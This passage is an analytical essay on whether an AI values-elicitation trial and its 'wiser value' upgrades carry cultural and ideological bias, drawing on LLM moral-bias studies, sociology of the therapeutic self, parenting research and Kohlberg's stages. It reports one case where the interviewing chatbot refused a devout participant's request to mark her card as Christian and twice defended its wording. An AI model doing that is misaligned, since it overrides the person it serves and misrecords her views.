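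The October 2023 version of the original trial included a "less wise" answer. A reader could use it to object to the direction of a story, but she still saw only GPT-4's case for that direction. The October report calls the two edges the builders dropped "bidirectional", but it doesn't explain whether readers saw those stories told in both directions.

A proper test would need more readers per story. Five hundred people reading three stories each makes 1,500 readings, or at most 15 per edge on average for a graph with 100 edges. Researchers would need roughly 160 readers for each version to reliably distinguish 70% approval in one direction from 55% in the other, so 1,500 readings would have covered only four or five pairs. A less demanding option is to reverse half the stories and compare average approval across all pairs. This would show how much the direction of the telling matters overall,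 but it wouldn't identify which edges to trust.

### Cultural skew in models' moral judgments

Without that experiment, critics have to rely on indirect evidence that GPT-4 would favor some stories over others. Several studies have found that language models' own moral judgments are narrower than people's and closer to Western opinion.

The most relevant study for an American trial is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026), which compares the reasons that people and models give for their moral judgments. Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and more than 50,000 judgments by commenters. They had ten language models judge the same dilemmas, then sorted everyone's reasons into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten.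 Autonomy was the most common value for both groups, but it made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

If GPT-4 has the same tendency, it might often classify two values as "really about" autonomy or something close to it. Russo and colleagues found that inclusivity was the value most underrepresented in the models, so the narrowness is hard to explain simply as liberal bias. Reddit commenters also don't represent the American public well, let alone humanity.

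A trial outside the United States raises the question of whether a model adapts when people use another language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4, 13 survey questions about how justifiable something is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times in every language that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country, then compared the model's average answers with those of people living there. The model's answers matched best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They differed less between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world than people's answers do, mainly on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where they clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. On political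 violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's do.

Newer models show a related pattern. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models, some of them from 2026, in six languages and compared their verdicts with those of people who had judged the dilemmas in their own language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The verdicts varied by language, but the reasoning of the best-performing model varied much less. That model relied most on utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, in every language except Hindi. The woman in the interview had argued from divine command theory, on which an act is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it. Such arguments made up no more than 3% of the model's reasoning in any language, including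 Arabic.

Anyone who runs the interviews abroad will also have to choose which language the model reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the reasoning language separately from the language of the dilemma, using English and Chinese. In the nine models they could test fully, switching the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for switching the language of the dilemma. A team that translated the chatbot's questions but let the model keep reasoning in English might therefore miss the larger effect.

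Telling a model which country to speak for may not help much. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill in a moral questionnaire as if they came from each of 19 cultural contexts. Real people's answers differed between countries, especially on authority, loyalty and purity. One of the Llama models flattened the differences on authority and loyalty, and one of the Mistral models gave statistically indistinguishable answers across countries on 34 of the 36 questions. A small Qwen model did so on only two, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

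### Answering a survey and conducting an interview

In each of these studies the model gave its own verdict, whereas in the trial it asked people for theirs. Human interviewers with strong opinions can still accurately record what someone else believes, and a model that condemns or permits abortion in a survey might do the same. Conversely, a model with balanced survey answers could still steer people toward their feelings if instructed to.

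The instructions may explain much of what happened to the devout participant. They told the chatbot to look for personal stories and for what people attend to when they choose, and the cards had to be lists of such things. Given the same instructions, a model trained entirely on sermons might have produced a similar card. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model's training, researchers could run the same interview script with several models and several scripts with the same model. People from the participant's own tradition could then compare the cards with what she had said.

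The survey evidence is more relevant to the stories, because the model writes them without a participant to correct it. It has to judge what two values have in common and what someone learned by moving between them. The studies measured moral judgments of this kind, so a skew in their results is a better reason to expect a skew in the stories. That would still be only a prediction about the trial until someone tested it by reversing the stories.

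Klingefjord and colleagues can say a good deal in defense of the interviews. Participants could edit their cards, and 95% felt well represented even after duplicates were merged. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed the values they submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did, which would be hard to explain if the interviewer had quietly turned conservatives into liberals. Some of the values collected also leaned conservative, such as helping the girl find people with more life experience or see her life through the eyes of someone older.

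These results make wholesale distortion unlikely. They are weaker evidence about particular omissions, because a participant can feel well represented by a card that leaves out her most divisive claim. But the devout participant said what was wrong with her card as soon as she saw it. The chatbot had invited changes and could have met her request by adding the word "Christian", but instead it explained twice why the card was fine as it stood.

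Better instructions could fix that, but they would not help with the transition stories, which participants could not edit. A reader who thought GPT-4 had misunderstood discipline or the Bible could only vote against the story or say she wasn't sure.

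## From discipline to curiosity, and the therapeutic ideal of the self

Klingefjord and colleagues use the move from discipline to curiosity to explain what they mean by a gain in wisdom. The example comes from the trial's parenting question about a boy who won't do his homework. Critics of American culture have described similar moves since the 1960s, and many doubted that people who made such moves were becoming wiser.

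### The two upgrades

Under the card "Inspiring Discipline", ChatGPT should "inspire and instill discipline". The card lists examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined actions bring. Under "Igniting Curiosity", ChatGPT should spark "genuine curiosity in the user" and help the user spark it in others, such as a child. That card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user "towards their passions".

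The reasoning behind the upgrade has three steps:

1. The point of discipline is to give people a sense of achievement and help them grow.
2. Curiosity leads to achievement and growth more effectively, and people enjoy it more.
3. So when motivation is the problem, someone who has learned to choose by curiosity no longer needs discipline.

Psychologists can test step 2. Step 1 is a claim about what discipline is for, and people from another tradition could reject it without disputing any fact about children. Step 3 goes further than the other two justify. Curiosity might work better on average and still leave gaps, such as a spelling list that no child finds interesting. But in the Meaning Alignment Institute's story, the person realizes that curiosity "covers everything they need".

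The story that Klingefjord and colleagues print doesn't help with this, because it is about a narrator who drops their own routines, not about a child. A reader could agree that the narrator learned something and still doubt that the lesson applies to a ten-year-old, who may not have any routines to drop.

The graph shows a similar shift on religion. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants widely endorsed "Faith-anchored personal growth" as wiser than "Religious Adherence", the devout participant's card. Under the winning card, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. They present this result as evidence that winning values are less ideological than the statements people start with.

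In both cases the old value refers to a standard outside the person and the new one to something inside. However, Klingefjord and colleagues picked these examples from a much larger graph, and other edges don't fit the pattern. In the abortion case, participants agreed that helping a confused person engage with her confusion is better than helping her just follow her intuition. They also judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other.

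### The critics

The American sociologist Philip Rieff made the classic version of this complaint in *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966). In a *therapeutic culture*, people describe good and bad lives mainly in the language of psychological health and self-understanding. Rieff thought that earlier cultures had helped unhappy people by binding them more closely to a shared purpose, with firm prohibitions. After Freud, he argued, well-being became the purpose, and people began to judge religions and moral codes by how much they contributed to it. He would probably have objected most to step 1, because people who keep a rule for the sake of their own growth have a reason to drop it as soon as something else works better.

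Robert Bellah and four colleagues looked for this outlook in interviews with more than 200 Americans, most of them white and middle-class. In *Habits of the Heart* (1985), they call it *expressive individualism*, the view that each person has a unique core of feeling and that living well means discovering and expressing it. Their most famous example is a young nurse they call Sheila Larson, who had had a good deal of therapy. She believed in God but couldn't remember when she had last gone to church. She called her faith "Sheilaism", "just my own little voice". For her, it meant being gentle with yourself and taking care of each other.

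Another of their interviews is very close to a transition story. A businessman they call Brian Palmer worked extremely long hours until his marriage broke up, then remarried and put his family first. Most readers would probably say he became wiser. His explanation, that he now found family life more satisfying, troubled Bellah and colleagues. He had given the same kind of reason for his earlier pursuit of success, so he could not say why the new life was better and not just more to his taste.

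Bellah and colleagues concluded that many Americans live by commitments they can't properly describe. Individualism is their first language, and the religious and civic languages in which they could explain their loyalties have become second languages. This is awkward both for anyone who collects values by interview and for critics who read the cards. A mother might insist on homework out of duty but tell a chatbot about the sense of achievement because people around her talk that way, so therapeutic wording on her card would be weak evidence that her values are therapeutic.

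The sociologist Eva Illouz, in *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008), traced how the language of psychologists spread through companies, self-help books and television. She found that therapeutic life stories tend to follow the same pattern, in which someone suffers, discovers what has been holding them back, and reinterprets the past in that light. GPT-4's story about discipline also follows this pattern, moving from exhaustion to realization. But Illouz did not share the regret of Rieff and Bellah. She thought people adopted therapeutic language largely because it helped them with real difficulties at home and at work, and she wanted sociologists to explain how. She also argued that fluency in talking about feelings gives middle-class people an advantage, which could matter when the values come from interviews.

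In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel attributes to the philosopher John Rawls the detached, choosing self that communitarians reject. Sandel calls this self prior to its ends. He argues that if none of a person's attachments were part of who she is, she would not be ideally free, because she could reason only from how strongly she wanted various things.

Sandel later applied this to religion. In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), he argues that American courts have come to treat religious liberty as a freedom to choose one's beliefs, which misdescribes believers who see their observance as a duty of conscience they are not free to give up. So a card about "personal conscience" could describe either Sheila Larson, whose conscience is her own voice, or a believer who hears God's commands in hers.

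### The wording of the cards

Several phrases fit the critics' diagnosis. "Passions" suggests that the person already has something inside to express, and "genuine" implies that other motives are less real. "Personal growth" is standard therapeutic vocabulary. The clearest example is "Embodied Authenticity", a card that Klingefjord and colleagues use only to illustrate how many things people can mean by honesty. A person who holds this value tries to speak in line with "my authentic self", noticing sensations of openness or constriction and moments when words "resonate in my body". The card next to it, about matching one's claims to the strength of the evidence, contains almost no therapeutic language, so the format doesn't force people to use it.

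Other phrases fit the therapeutic ideal badly. Igniting curiosity includes helping others become curious, so it isn't purely about the self. Curiosity also directs attention outward, since someone who spends hours reading about the stars is thinking about them and has to accept what astronomers have found, whether or not it suits her. "Faith-anchored" likewise ties growth to something the believer did not invent, and evangelical Christians who talk about a personal relationship with God are not usually borrowing from therapists.

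The discipline card mentions inspiration and a sense of achievement, but not duty, respect for parents or teachers, keeping promises or being useful to others. Much of the older justification for discipline was therefore missing before anyone compared it with curiosity. This partly supports the critics, since even the supposedly traditional value is described in the language of self-fulfillment. But participants who approved this upgrade did not rank self-expression above duty, because neither card was about duty.

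### Chinese mothers and "training"

If step 1 is culturally particular, there should be parents who value discipline for other reasons. The psychologist Ruth Chao studied some of them. Earlier research had linked authoritarian parenting, which demands obedience with little explanation or warmth, to poor school results among European-Americans. But Asian-American high school students rated their parents as more authoritarian than other students rated theirs, and had the highest grades. In *Beyond Parental Control and Authoritarian Parenting Style* (1994), Chao suggested that the concept of authoritarian parenting didn't describe Chinese families properly.

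Chao compared 50 immigrant Chinese mothers in Los Angeles, most of them from Taipei, with 50 European-American mothers. All were upper middle class and had preschool children. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including 13 based on Chinese ideas of *chiao shun*, or training. She traces these ideas partly to Confucian teaching about what parents and children owe each other.

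| Measure | Chinese mothers | European-American mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers must train a child to work very hard and be disciplined (average, 1–5) | 3.96 | 2.36 |
| Mothers express love mainly by helping a child succeed, especially in school (average, 1–5) | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Affection, reasoning with the child and encouraging independence (scale total, 14–70) | 63.3 | 62.9 |

The Chinese mothers also scored much higher on the authoritarian scale, but they weren't any colder or less willing to explain themselves (last row of the table). The groups still differed on training after Chao adjusted for education and both parenting scales. She argues that Chinese parents set firm standards for the sake of harmony with others and the integrity of the family, and combine them with great closeness and sacrifice. The related word *guan* means "to govern", but can also mean "to care for" or "to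 love".

Many of these mothers would presumably reject step 1, or at least find it incomplete. Chao's account also challenges step 2. She suggests that teaching children early to work hard can foster self-motivation. If so, interest may grow out of discipline.

Part of the difference was in how the mothers understood the word "training". The European-American mothers often associated it with being "militaristic" or "regimented", while the Chinese mothers took it to mean a stricter kind of teaching. American participants in the trial may have reacted similarly to "discipline" when they saw it next to "curiosity".

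Chao surveyed the opinions of only 100 prosperous mothers in one city, and she did not test whether training improved children's school results. The standard parenting scales were not very reliable, particularly for the European-Americans, so her adjustment for those scales is rough. But her study is good evidence that well-educated, affectionate parents can disagree about what discipline is for.

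### When mothers choose

Iyengar and Lepper's first experiment in *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999) involved Asian-American and Anglo-American children aged seven to nine, according to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*. Some picked one of six activities themselves, some did an activity they believed their mothers had chosen, and some did one the experimenter had chosen. Anglo-American children were more motivated when they chose for themselves than when anyone else chose, including their mothers. Asian-American children were most motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them. According to Hernandez and Iyengar (2001), in *What Drives Whom?*, the two groups performed equally well on the activity but differed in how committed they were to it.

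The second experiment, which Henrich and colleagues cite, involved trivial choices. Fifth-graders played a computer math game. Some picked details such as the icon for their game piece, while others had to use icons that someone else had picked. Choosing for themselves led the European-American children, more than the Asian-American children, to prefer harder problems, engage with the task and say they liked math. Choices made by trusted people, this time their peers, motivated the Asian-American children most.

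Neither experiment compares discipline with curiosity. The researchers measured intrinsic motivation, meaning willingness to do a task for its own sake, which is close to the curiosity card's goal for the child. The Asian-American children developed this motivation when their mothers or peers made the choices. So the results are more of a problem for the advice to look for the child's existing passions than for the goal of getting him interested.

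Failure may also motivate people differently across cultures. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment in which Steven Heine and colleagues gave Canadians and Japanese a fake creativity test, told them they had done well or badly, and then left them alone with a similar task. The Canadians persisted longer after success, while the Japanese persisted longer after failure. A teacher of the Canadians would probably do well to watch for when someone's eyes light up, but a teacher of the Japanese might do better to point out what still needs work.

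These researchers generally explain such results with a theory about how people understand the self. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) argues that people in many Western societies understand the self as independent, whereas many other people understand it as interdependent with those around them. Matsumoto (1999) objects that no study supports the theory because none tests its basic logic. If he is right, the children still differed, but we know less about why.

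The contrast may partly reflect class. *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2010) describes middle-class American life as offering more money and more opportunities for choice than working-class life, and cites research on how carefully middle-class parents cultivate their children's personal preferences. The trial's sample did not match the US population by income, so what seems to be an American ideal might be the ideal of one part of American society.

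### Autonomy without independence

Supporters of self-determination theory, a school of psychology that Edward Deci and Richard Ryan founded, can reply to much of this by distinguishing autonomy from independence. People are independent if they don't rely on others, and autonomous if they endorse what they are doing. A daughter who follows her parents' wishes because she thinks they are right is autonomous, and a teenager who rebels only to impress his friends may not be. A child who works hard at the activity his mother picked could be acting autonomously too, if he trusts her and makes her choice his own.

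Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested the idea in 2003 with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked why people followed various individualist and collectivist cultural practices, with possible reasons ranging from outside pressure and guilt to personal conviction. In all four countries, people who acted more from conviction reported greater well-being. Participants had also internalized egalitarian practices more than hierarchical ones.

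This is fairly good evidence that people outside the West benefit from being able to endorse what they do, which counts against the suggestion that autonomy in every sense is a Western preference. The study was correlational, though, so happier people may find it easier to endorse their society's customs. Rieff would also have noticed that the researchers measured benefit by psychological well-being, so a believer who thinks obedience matters more than feeling well could accept every result without changing her mind.

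The theory also gives less support to the curiosity upgrade than it might seem to. Its supporters hold that people can act autonomously either because something interests them or because they see why it matters. A boy who does dull homework because he wants to become an engineer acts autonomously without being curious about the homework. A parent who explains why the work matters and expects him to do it could therefore support his autonomy just as well as one who looks for his passions.

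### Taylor's defense of authenticity

Charles Taylor, whose account of moral learning underlies the definition of a wiser value, defended the ideal that Rieff and Bellah attacked. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), he agrees that the search for self-fulfillment often becomes shallow and self-absorbed. But he thinks being true to oneself is a genuine moral ideal, and that critics should hold people to a better version of it instead of dismissing it.

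Taylor argues that the shallow version defeats itself. People's choices can only be significant if some things matter whether or not they choose them. Deciding that it is important to have exactly 3,732 hairs on your head doesn't make it important. History, nature, other people's needs or God can give a life significance because they involve demands that the person didn't invent. People also work out who they are in conversation with others, so someone who treats every relationship as a means to self-discovery damages the relationships that self-discovery depends on.

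He then separates how people hold an aim from what the aim is. They must find it convincing for themselves, but the aim can be anything from the rights of strangers to the will of God. Much of the criticism of the cards as therapeutic confuses the two. "Personal conscience" may describe only how a believer holds her faith, and the object of a passion for astronomy is astronomy rather than the self.

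But Taylor's correction also shows that the curiosity card lacks a view about which interests are worth having and what the boy in the question owes his teachers and family. He is already absorbed in his computer, and may have the light in his eyes that the card calls for. His parent is worried because he ignores something she thinks matters, and ChatGPT would need such a view to help her. A parent could use "genuine curiosity" to separate worthwhile interests from others, but only by bringing in standards that the card doesn't contain.

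### How far the example goes

The upgrade is probably sensible advice for many American families in its stated context, "When motivation is an issue". Iyengar and Lepper's results suggest that European-American children, at least, work more willingly when they have some say. A Chinese mother could also welcome curiosity in her child without giving up training. But the claim that a parent who has learned to use curiosity no longer needs discipline is unsupported, because it depends on step 1, which mothers like those Chao studied could reasonably reject.

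A fairer test would compare curiosity with a fuller version of discipline. The discipline card might mention starting early, staying close to the child while he practices, and showing him that his family depends on him. If American readers still preferred curiosity and readers in Taipei preferred discipline, critics would have much better evidence of a culturally particular ideal. If both groups looked for a value that included both, the method's defenders could reasonably call it a balancing value.

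The religious upgrade is harder to assess because no experiment on motivation bears on whether faith is really about growth. Even agreement on the winning card could be misleading. When the devout participant said she had "matured" in her faith, she meant she had come to accept what she took to be God's law on abortion. She could have approved "Faith-anchored personal growth" in that sense, while Sheila Larson could have approved it because she no longer needed a church to tell her what to believe.

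## Kohlberg's stages, an earlier scale of moral maturity accused of bias

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg spent about three decades studying moral growth, but some critics thought he was really measuring agreement with educated Western liberals. The dispute is directly relevant to upgrade judgments because researchers later interviewed people in dozens of countries, and one group of critics found a simple way to test whether a high score reflected maturity or politics.

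### Heinz and the six stages

Kohlberg began in the 1950s with 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. He asked them about moral dilemmas, and *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reprints the most famous one. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the money. The druggist won't lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

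Kohlberg didn't score the yes or no. He scored the reasons, which he sorted into six stages.

| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Powerful people lay down fixed rules | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2. Individualism and exchange | It serves a person's own interests, or it is a fair deal | His wife might return the favor some day |
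| 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives and meets the expectations of family and community | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die |
| 4. Maintaining the social order | It upholds laws and duties that keep society going | If everyone with a good reason stole, there would be chaos |
| 5. Social contract and individual rights | It respects rights and procedures that any good society should have | Her right to live outweighs his property |
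| 6. Universal principles | Everyone could accept it without knowing whose place they would occupy | Even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional, or principled. One person at stage 4 said there would be chaos if everybody set up his own beliefs about right and wrong, and that civilization needs "some sort of legal structure which people are sort of bound to follow". A young man at stage 5 said that Heinz had a duty to save his wife because "Life is more important than property", and should do the same for a stranger. He wanted the judge to uphold the law but punish Heinz lightly.

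People at stage 4 talk about a right to life as well as the law, but they base that right on the authority of their group or religion, such as the Bible. At stage 5, people try to work out for themselves what any society should protect. The devout participant in the American trial opposed abortion because God forbids killing, so Kohlberg's scorers would probably have put her at stage 4.

Kohlberg later dropped stage 6 from his scoring manual, partly because he and others weren't finding people who consistently reasoned that way. So the argument about the top of his scale is mostly about stage 5.

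### One order for everyone

Kohlberg wrote in 1971 that "almost all individuals in all cultures go through the same order" of stages (quoted in Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, 1999). He accepted that people develop at different speeds and that many stop before the last stage. He also accepted that cultures teach different beliefs, because he thought his stages described the reasoning underneath those beliefs. At stage 1, a child taught that fighting is wrong and a child taught that it is fine will both talk about whether they'd be punished. At stage 4, the first might say that constant fighting leads to anarchy, and the second that society breaks down if nobody defends his honor.

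Kohlberg also thought that the later stages were better. A person at stage 4 still sees that Heinz acted out of love, but considers what would happen if everyone did the same. A person at stage 5 also sees that a well-organized society can be unjust. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly say that a wiser value is supposed to take care of whatever the older value was for. Kohlberg applied the idea to whole ways of reasoning and put them in a single sequence.

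Kohlberg had evidence for the sequence, at least among American boys. According to Crain, he and his colleagues retested 51 of his original subjects every three or four years over two decades. None skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of going backward. But Kohlberg had revised his scoring system after earlier studies found some skipping and regression. He developed the new system on seven other boys, which is better than fitting it to the ones he then tested, but a skeptic could still say that he kept revising the scoring until the results fit his theory.

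Even a perfectly consistent sequence of stages would show only what usually comes later, not what is better, since people also tend to become more set in their ways with age. Kohlberg therefore needed a philosophical argument that stage 5 is better than stage 4, and his drew heavily on Immanuel Kant and John Rawls.

### The cultural challenge

In *Moral Development Research* (1974), subtitled "a case study of scientific cultural bias", Elizabeth Simpson disputed Kohlberg's claim that his stages were universal. She argued that he had generalized from too few societies, and that his highest stages reflected a Western philosophical tradition and the abstract way educated people learn to talk. People who had neither might look immature when they were only unfamiliar with that kind of argument.

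Kohlberg's own definitions gave her some support. *Stages of Moral Development According to Kohlberg*, which summarizes them, describes stage 5 as the "official" morality of the American government and Constitution. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who later developed a rival account of morality, titled his 1982 review of Kohlberg's work "Liberalism as Destiny".

John Snarey, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, tested the claim in *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development* (1985), a review of 45 studies from 27 countries. After accounting for interviewees' ages, he found stages 1 to 4 almost everywhere. People generally moved through them in order. Stage 5 was rare in every population. Most urban samples, including those outside the West, contained at least a little principled reasoning, but the samples from traditional villages and tribal societies contained none.

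Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) had described the same gap, citing Kenyan research among other work. In small, face-to-face communities, traditional adults did not reason at stages 5 or 6, and they did not reason mainly at stage 4.

Kohlberg's explanation was that villagers have little need for the later stages. Care and empathy work well among people who know each other, but someone who moves to a city has to deal with strangers and starts to see why formal law is useful. This is plausible, but it suggests that the later stages are more an adaptation to large societies than a sign of greater wisdom. A villager who already handles her disputes well might gain nothing from later-stage reasoning.

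Snarey suspected that the scoring manual was also missing something. Some people gave sophisticated answers that it had no place for:

- On an Israeli kibbutz, a collective settlement, some people said that the community should control the drug and give it to whoever needed it.
- Village leaders in Papua New Guinea held the whole community responsible. If nobody had helped Heinz and he stole, then everyone had helped to cause the theft.
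- Some people in India reasoned from the unity and sanctity of all life, including animal life.
- In Taiwan, some appealed to filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents.

A scorer using Kohlberg's manual could easily put such answers at stage 3 or 4, because they emphasize relationships or the group. But the people on the kibbutz went beyond defending their community's rules. They had a general view about who should control necessities, and plenty of existing societies would fail by that standard. In *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (2014), Snarey and Samuelson still hold that the first four stages are virtually universal and that some principled reasoning exists in all complex societies with elaborate education systems. They add that research outside the West, and among American minorities, has found genuine ethical principles beyond those in Kohlberg's manual.

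In *Moral Judgment Development Across Cultures* (2007), Gibbs, Basinger, Grime and Snarey reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that used a shorter questionnaire, which asks people why it matters to keep promises, tell the truth, save a life and so on. The results again largely supported a common path of development. However, the questionnaire goes up only to stage 4, because Gibbs doubted that postconventional reasoning was a further stage of the same kind. The review therefore strengthens the case for the lower part of Kohlberg's sequence but adds nothing to Snarey's earlier findings on the disputed postconventional stages.

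People almost everywhere seem to move from fear of punishment to concern for others, and many go on to think about society as a whole. Relativists would struggle to explain upgrade judgments that followed this path, but few of the upgrades from the American trial resemble a child's progress out of self-interest. Thoughtful adults can value discipline or curiosity, and Kohlberg's order worked less well for such adults.

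### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, thought Kohlberg's interviews were part of the problem, because people get credit only for reasoning they can explain aloud. This may be one reason stage 5 is so rare, in the United States as well as elsewhere. Rest and colleagues also point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, while those interviewed by Carol Gilligan, his best-known feminist critic, sounded like feminists.

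In the 1970s Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The original version has six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 questions someone might consider. One is "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld", a stage 4 concern. Another is whether it is only natural for a loving husband to steal, a stage 3 concern. The test-taker rates how important each question is and then ranks the top four.

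The ranking produces the P score, where P stands for "principled" (now usually called "postconventional"). In each dilemma, the question ranked first earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The P score is the percentage of points across all dilemmas that go to postconventional questions. For instance, someone who ranks such questions first and fourth in a dilemma gives them five of its ten points.

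The test also contains some impressive-sounding but meaningless questions, to catch people who choose whatever sounds most profound. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in philosophy and political science got the highest P scores, so Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. The Center, which maintains the test, also counts how often a person's decisions match the experts' and calls this index "Humanitarian/Liberalism".

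### Answering as a radical

By the early 1980s, researchers knew that people on the political left tended to get higher P scores than people on the right. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) describe two possible explanations. People's level of moral reasoning might influence their politics, or the supposed stages might be rival ideologies, and people might choose whichever reasons best express their political identity.

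Emler, Renwick and Malone tested these explanations in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983). They gave the DIT to left-wing, moderate and right-wing university students. Each student answered once as themselves and once as either a conservative or a radical would.

The right-wing students raised their P scores when they answered as radicals. If a low score meant that a student's reasoning was less developed, pretending to be a radical should not have helped her much, just as pretending to be a mathematician would not help her solve equations. The students could evidently pick out the principled considerations but had ranked other things higher when answering for themselves.

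The result was also awkward for the view among Kohlberg's followers that people prefer the most advanced reasoning they can grasp. Rest had found that adolescents liked the highest-stage arguments they heard, even when they didn't fully understand them. But the right-wing students recognized the supposedly better reasons and still preferred others. Emler and his co-authors drew a sweeping conclusion, which Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) quote in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*: "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing."

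The experiment doesn't establish quite that much, because a student can recognize the kind of thing radicals say without being able to reason that way herself, and a multiple-choice test makes this easier. But that explanation still counts against the DIT, since it means people can score high by recognizing a political style.

In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) repeated the test in Greece with 75 politically active students and graduates. They answered from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one, and he concluded that the results supported Emler's interpretation. He also discussed whether the role-playing instructions had affected the pattern of answers. This is a reasonable worry, because people asked to answer as a political opponent know what the experiment is about. *Morality vs. ideology (2002)*, a study in accounting ethics, partly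 avoids this problem by comparing different groups of people instead of asking the same people twice. It also found evidence of political bias in the DIT.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to fake a high score by pretending to have strong principles of justice. They couldn't, though they should have been able to if the P score reflected only a choice of ideology.

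The two findings can be reconciled, because the same test could measure development in a 13-year-old and ideology in a 23-year-old. Hau's students were young and probably had not yet learned to recognize postconventional arguments. Most university students have, so differences among them are more likely to reflect what they care about. Emler and his co-authors made their claim about adults.

### The reply from Minnesota

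Rest, Darcia Narvaez, Stephen Thoma and their colleagues defended the DIT while giving up some of Kohlberg's claims. They treat similarity between cultures as a question for research rather than assuming it as part of the stages. They also replaced the six stages with three ways of thinking about cooperation, called personal interests, maintaining norms and postconventional. People use a mixture of these and gradually shift toward the later ones.

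Rest and colleagues agree that P scores correlate with politics, typically between .40 and .65. They expect this because people who stop treating existing authority as beyond question will often find liberal positions more appealing. They add that height and weight are also correlated but are not the same thing. They also think the DIT behaves like a measure of development. Education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores in large samples ranging from junior high school students to PhDs, students make large gains during college, and scores correlate above .60 with a test of how well people understand moral arguments.

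The comprehension result is good evidence that the score partly reflects skill. The college gains are harder to interpret. Students may learn to reason better or learn which reasons educated people respect, and most of them probably learn some of both.

Narvaez and colleagues addressed the political challenge more directly by studying a conservative Baptist congregation and a liberal United Church of Christ congregation in the same Minnesota neighborhood. After excluding anyone with missing or inconsistent answers, they had 50 Baptists and 46 members of the liberal church. The Baptists averaged a P score of 32.4, compared with 41.7 in the liberal church, although the Baptists were slightly better educated.

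The researchers then tried to predict people's opinions on civil liberties, including abortion, free speech, gay rights and religion in schools. Which church someone attended explained 27% of the variation in these opinions. The P score, belief in literal Christian doctrine, and self-rated politics (from liberal to conservative) together explained 62%, a multiple correlation of .79. When the researchers applied the same formula to 62 university students, it explained 59%.

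The P score improved the prediction even after Narvaez and colleagues controlled for religious belief and political identity. In the churches it was the strongest of the three predictors, narrowly ahead of religious belief. Among the students, political identity was about twice as strong a predictor as either of the others. They conclude that moral judgment and ideology influence each other but that neither is reducible to the other.

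They do show that the P score contains information that a person's political label leaves out. But the label was a single rating from 1 to 5, which can't capture much of anyone's politics. Two people who both call themselves moderate may disagree about censorship or the rights of the accused, and the DIT could be measuring that difference. The opinions they were trying to predict were also political. One of the researchers had built the opinion questionnaire from the items that best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from one that defended them selectively. The study therefore shows that the P score helps to predict support for civil liberties, which Emler would also have expected. Narvaez and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the DIT was a valid measure of development, based on earlier studies.

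One of their findings counts against a simple political reading of the P score. Literal religious belief was highest among people with middling scores and lower at both ends. If the score only measured how liberal people were, belief should have fallen steadily as scores rose. A peak in the middle fits better with the idea that people first learn the importance of shared rules and later start to question them.

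The Minnesota group also broadened the top of the scale, defining postconventional thinkers as people who appeal to ideals that others could share and that are open to debate. This definition includes Rawls, the libertarian Robert Nozick and the communitarian Michael Sandel, but excludes people who base moral obligation on a claim to know God's will and don't accept that the claim is open to scrutiny. People on both the left and the right can therefore reach the top, but many devout believers can't unless they change how they hold their faith. *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology? (Langbert, 2010)* raises a similar objection, arguing that the DIT in effect ranks Kant and Mill as more mature than Hume, Aristotle or Hegel.

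### Experts and voters

In Kohlberg's method, researchers first decide the order of the stages. A trained scorer then places a person at a stage based on the reasons the person gives. In the American trial, participants' votes determined the order of the values.

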